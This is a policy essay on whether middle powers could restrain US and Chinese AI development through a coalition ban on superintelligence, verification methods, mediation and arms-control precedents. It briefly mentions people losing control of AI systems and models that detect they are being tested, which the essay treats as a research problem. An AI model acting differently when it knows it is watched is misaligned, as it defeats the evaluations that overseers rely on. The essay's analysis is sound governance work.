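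Despite their different arguments, the two camps overlap. Leicht and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on AI risk, both advise the Astralis Foundation programme, which funds work on building leverage and on using it to make AI safer. Some requests also serve both purposes. If Australia offers a developer land and power in return for guaranteed access to its models, it could ask in the same contract for its safety institute to test each model before release, and for prompt warning of serious incidents. A minister could defend both requests as ordinary national interest because they would protect Australians, and neither would burden the developer much. The contract would still be vulnerable to the American government, as Britain's testing arrangements were in September.

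## Can states without frontier developers restrain those that have them?

A developer might accept early testing as part of a data-centre contract because it would lose little by agreeing. Some campaigners want middle powers to demand an end to work on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. No developer would concede that in such a contract. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have published a plan for ending this work without waiting for the United States or China. More modestly, middle powers could also act as go-betweens, bringing together scientists from rival countries and working out how to check a future agreement.

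### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

The plan rests on a forecast in an earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. The paper predicts that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, and the race will end in one of three ways: one country dominates all the others, people lose control of the AI systems, or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader. A middle power could back one superpower and hope for good treatment, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". But even if that superpower won, kept control of its AI and avoided a war, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower mistreated it.

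For limits on development, the plan refers to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models.

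These limits would stop the middle powers' own projects too. Switzerland's Apertus took roughly six times the permitted computation, and Mistral's Large 4 roughly twenty times. The cap on chips is also strict. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, which is generous, 16 hidden chips could perform

16 × 10^15 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 10^22 operations a week.

They would reach the lower threshold in a week but need about two years to reach the upper one.

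Better algorithms would gradually undermine both thresholds. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a training run at the lower threshold would then match one at the upper threshold today. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

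In MIRI's draft, the United States and China lead the coalition and form its first executive council. Conjecture and ControlAI instead propose that middle powers adopt the limits first and then press everyone else to accept them. Under their plan, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying certain AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, members would move on to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, because the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack. All members would act at the same time, so that any retaliation fell on the whole group.

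### Who would sign?

The agreement would not take effect until its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. A government that signed early would therefore not have to impose sanctions until many others were ready to do the same.

The EU has about 18% of world GDP at market exchange rates but less than 6% of the world's population. India has about 3.5% of GDP and 18% of the population, so the two could activate the agreement alone. Without India, the population condition is harder to meet than the GDP condition. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and Nigeria together have only about 20% of the world's population.

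However, India has been moving closer to Washington. In November it signed the US-led supply-chain declaration, as did several other possible members of the coalition. According to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), a report from the American state broadcaster VOA, the signatories called for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and supply-chain disruption. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan would have the same governments disrupt America's supply chain.

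Members would find it harder to keep to the plan than to sign it. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to unite against American tariff threats, and Nagy argues in *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* that such resistance is structurally impossible because the United States also guarantees their security. Each country could hope to get better terms by settling first. Those disputes were about ordinary trade, and an embargo on the United States would provoke much heavier pressure. Leicht's complaint that the plan has no exits and rewards defectors handsomely is hard to dismiss.

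The plan acknowledges that its first version did not deal with this properly. It suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, but relies mainly on conviction. It argues that a government would be difficult to tempt if it expected even the best outcome of the race to end its country's independence. That is probably true, but few governments expect this today. Gabriel Alfour, under whose name the plan appeared online, has written that a single G20 country could once have made a ban its priority, but that such leadership now seems inconceivable.

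Forethought, a research organisation, gives nearly the opposite advice. It argues that the United States needs help to beat China, and that friendly middle powers should provide it in return for access and safeguards. This is the Vassal's Wager on better terms. A government that depends on American troops would accept this much more readily than an embargo, but it would still have to trust the United States to keep the bargain after winning.

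### What would make a superpower stop?

Sanctions would hurt the coalition before they hurt the United States. Import restrictions would immediately cut off businesses and hospitals in member states from American AI services. An export ban on chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect because chips already in American data centres would keep working, and the United States could retaliate in the meantime.

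The penalties would also have to outweigh what a superpower expected to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American leaders saw a 30% chance of winning an advantage worth $50 trillion. The expected gain would be

0.3 × $50 trillion = $15 trillion,

so the sanctions would have to cost about half of America's annual output. But if the same leaders also saw a 10% chance of losing control, at a cost of $150 trillion, the expected loss would be $15 trillion as well, and they would have no reason to continue even without sanctions. Persuading a superpower that the danger is real could therefore do as much as an embargo, at far less risk to the middle powers.

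Timing is the plan's central difficulty. Critics point out that if leaders in Washington or Beijing thought ASI was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic costs to build it first. The plan's proponents agree that this worry is reasonable. They hope that a coalition formed early would need only diplomacy and trade pressure, and that harsher economic measures could at least slow the superpowers while members strengthened their military deterrence. But most governments will not risk an embargo until they are frightened, and whatever frightens them may also convince the superpowers that ASI is close. The plan has its best chance if a serious accident alarms everyone while ASI still looks distant.

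The self-defence clause is the least convincing part. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. Other writers have proposed threats of force between great powers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines the argument that great powers will stop each other's projects with cyberattacks, or even with strikes on data centres and power supplies. Great powers have nuclear weapons to discourage a counter-attack, but most middle powers do not. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its draft also permits narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing ASI if other methods fail. Under that scheme, though, the two strongest countries would enforce the rules, whereas Conjecture and ControlAI would have weaker states threaten a stronger one that protects many of them.

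### What outsiders can see

American and Chinese companies sell or publish models trained with more than 10^24 operations, so other states can tell without inspections that this training is happening. Verification becomes necessary when a superpower says it has stopped such training. It also matters for research inside a company, because the heaviest penalties would depend on how dangerous that research was.

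Some ways of checking on another state's AI development don't require its consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers satellite images, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. A large data centre is difficult to hide from all of these, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates whether a state could put one under the sea, and whether heat or sound would reveal it. The survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars on evasion.

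It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Remote checks are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update a chip's built-in software.

A chip's location is easier to check than its work. One method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is to send the chip a message from a trusted server and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most

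5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away.

The chip still has to answer, and its location does not reveal whether it is training anything.

A coalition of middle powers could detect large construction projects and suspicious shipments, but it could not confirm that a superpower had stopped unless the superpower let inspectors in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept that much monitoring, and compares the problem with the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear work that the Soviet Union rejected.

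### Singapore's scientists and a direct line

A state can act as a go-between without the power to compel anyone. On 26 April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments to agree on priorities for safety research, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It held a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. A Chinese government think tank took part, as did the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. The published list of contributors includes nobody from the American testing centre.

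*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records agreement on some of the most sensitive problems in the field. It calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and for ways to check the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI. It also makes society's resilience a main area of research, because rising misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

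This is real agreement between people whose governments and employers compete. But they call the result a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and it doesn't require anyone to fund the research. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods. Another scientific meeting cannot provide those incentives.

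Washington and Beijing have also begun to talk directly. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, held about eight hours of talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, before Trump and Xi agreed on their incident hotline in September, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said officials would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. VOA reported on 16 November that the hotline was not yet working.

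Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

The United States and China still lack a definition of an AI incident. The Tribune notes that both sides in the Cold War knew what a nuclear incident looked like when they set up their hotline in 1963. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects both governments to need reporting rules for their own companies first, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he sees an AI agent breaking into systems in either country as a likely trigger. Singapore or Switzerland could draft a definition and test it on the break-ins of 2026. A go-between could also pass warnings to countries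 outside the bilateral channel.

A good mediator has to be acceptable to both sides. Singapore joined the American supply-chain declaration, and China objects to such exclusive groups. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA, argues that American security partners could use the Pax Silica alliance as a starting point for shared standards on military AI. That might persuade the United States to listen to them, but China would find them less credible as mediators.

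### Inspectors and machines that both sides trust

Neutral countries could also supply inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as usable now, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An American company would worry that a Chinese inspector might study its chips or security. It would probably worry less about a Swiss inspector, although any inspector could leak secrets. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to want independent ways of checking each other, so neutral inspectors would probably work alongside their own instead of replacing them.

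Technology could reduce how much an inspector has to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would capture the traffic so that both parties could check it later, without relying on a processor that only one of them trusted. The design is still schematic, and someone has to build the device, try to cheat it and measure how much it slows the data centre down. A middle power can fund that work before either superpower wants a treaty.

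Demand for checks on chip exports is more immediate, because the United States already wants to catch smugglers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that governments could use this work to test methods for later agreements. China may be reluctant to trust tools that Washington developed to enforce controls against it, which is a good reason for a third country to test and publish them.

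### What can rivals share?

Joint research carries its own risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether cooperation in each of four areas of safety work could make AI more capable in general, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Main danger | What rivals could share more safely |
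|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A hidden back door, or exposure of a data centre's hardware and security | Open-source tools, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw |
| Common procedures | Governments bending standards to favour their own companies | Definitions of an incident, and criteria for judging developers' safety plans |
| Infrastructure | Someone using shared computers to build a dangerous system | Testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot |
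| Evaluations | Revealing how to get more out of a model, or where a country is vulnerable | Tests for false or biased answers, and research on how reliable tests are |

They judged verification methods and common procedures the easier areas. A verification method can confirm one side's claim, such as how much computation it used, without showing how to build a better model. Common procedures mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are harder because a technique that brings out a model's full ability in a test can also improve the model in use. Some developers have adopted one such technique, telling models to "think step by step".

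States have useful precedents for sharing only part of a sensitive technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough at the time to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

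By this reasoning, it would be safer for the United States and China to start by warning each other about incidents than by sharing methods for testing advanced systems. If they share tests, Bucknall and colleagues recommend avoiding those that involve hacking or weapons. Governments worry most about these dangers, so the safest exchange might be of limited use.

### Four earlier attempts

States without a dangerous technology have tried to control it before, with very different results.

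| Attempt | Who controlled the technology | What middle powers brought | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic experts' group, from 1976 | Nuclear-armed states | Recording stations, scientists and a chairman | The methods were ready for the test-ban talks; the treaty is not in force |
| Australia Group, from 1985 | Chemical companies in member states, including the United States | Control over their own exports | Members adopted common controls; other suppliers remained |
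| Landmine ban, 1997 | Many armies, including those of future members | Their own mines to give up | Members destroyed their stocks; the United States, Russia and China stayed out |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Nine nuclear-armed states | A legal and moral condemnation | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

The seismic group is the best precedent for a go-between. Sweden proposed it in Geneva in 1976, when there was no prospect of an early ban on all nuclear tests, and Swedish scientists chaired it for the next twenty years. A one-kiloton underground explosion in hard rock registers at about magnitude 4, so countries without nuclear weapons could detect foreign tests from their own territory. American and Soviet scientists took part from early on. The group ran large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. At first, stations mostly exchanged short measurements, such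 as a seismic wave's arrival time, and later they sent whole recordings to common data centres.

Experts solved the technical problem of monitoring a nuclear test ban, but they could not make the great powers accept the obligation. Governments already had a tested design for the monitoring network when negotiations began in 1994. India blocked the final text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in 1996. The network went on to detect all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

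The Australia Group is closer to the trade restrictions in the superintelligence plan. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and much of the material had come from ordinary companies in Western countries. Australia invited the governments of those countries to agree on what to control. The group now includes 42 countries and the EU. Members keep common lists of chemicals and equipment, and before approving a sale that another member has refused, they are expected to consult that member. The arrangement is not legally binding. It worked as well as it did because members controlled the supply and the main target was much weaker than they were. Even so, Iraq kept using chemical weapons until 1988.

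Canada led the effort to ban landmines. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban, outside the UN forum where any state could block one. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The treaty also had some influence on non-members by making mines less respectable, but the United States still decided in 2024 to supply them to Ukraine, which is a member. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also led some members to reconsider. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have all withdrawn since December 2025, with Finland leaving eight months before it launched the Call for Control.

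The campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons borrowed much from the landmine campaign, but the states that voted for the treaty had no such weapons to give up. The vote was 122 to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, a nuclear alliance, as do Norway and Canada, which stayed away from the negotiations for that reason. Since taking effect for its members in 2021, the treaty has given campaigners a legal standard to cite, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has disarmed because of it.

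### Why AI is harder

Middle powers had the most effect when they could give up their own landmines, withhold their own chemical exports, or detect nuclear tests from seismic waves without needing permission. For a ban on superintelligence, their position is closest to that of the states behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but some of them also make equipment that frontier developers need. Restricting exports of that equipment would resemble the Australia Group's controls on chemicals, except that the United States belongs to that group and would be the target of the new restrictions.

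Partial membership would also achieve less in a ban on superintelligence than in the landmine treaty. Each country that gives up landmines reduces the number that can hurt people, even if Russia keeps its own. If a hundred countries gave up superintelligence and one American company built it, the hundred would face almost the same danger as before. The plan from Conjecture and ControlAI therefore needs penalties severe enough to bring in every superpower, and is much riskier for its members than the landmine treaty was.

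Observatories abroad can record the seismic waves from a nuclear test. The closest equivalents for a training run are heat, electricity use and chip purchases, and none of them shows what a company is training. Frontier AI is also harder to give up than landmines because it earns money and has many uses that governments want, whereas commanders could replace landmines with other weapons. A minister who supports a ban has to explain why the country should give up future medicines or software to avoid a danger that most voters have never seen.

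The Swedish-led experts had 18 years between their first meeting and the start of negotiations. AI verification may have to be developed in far less time, while chips and training methods keep changing. A middle power could start testing what works before there is a treaty by installing a monitoring device in a data centre on its own soil, publishing the design, and inviting American and Chinese engineers to try to cheat it.
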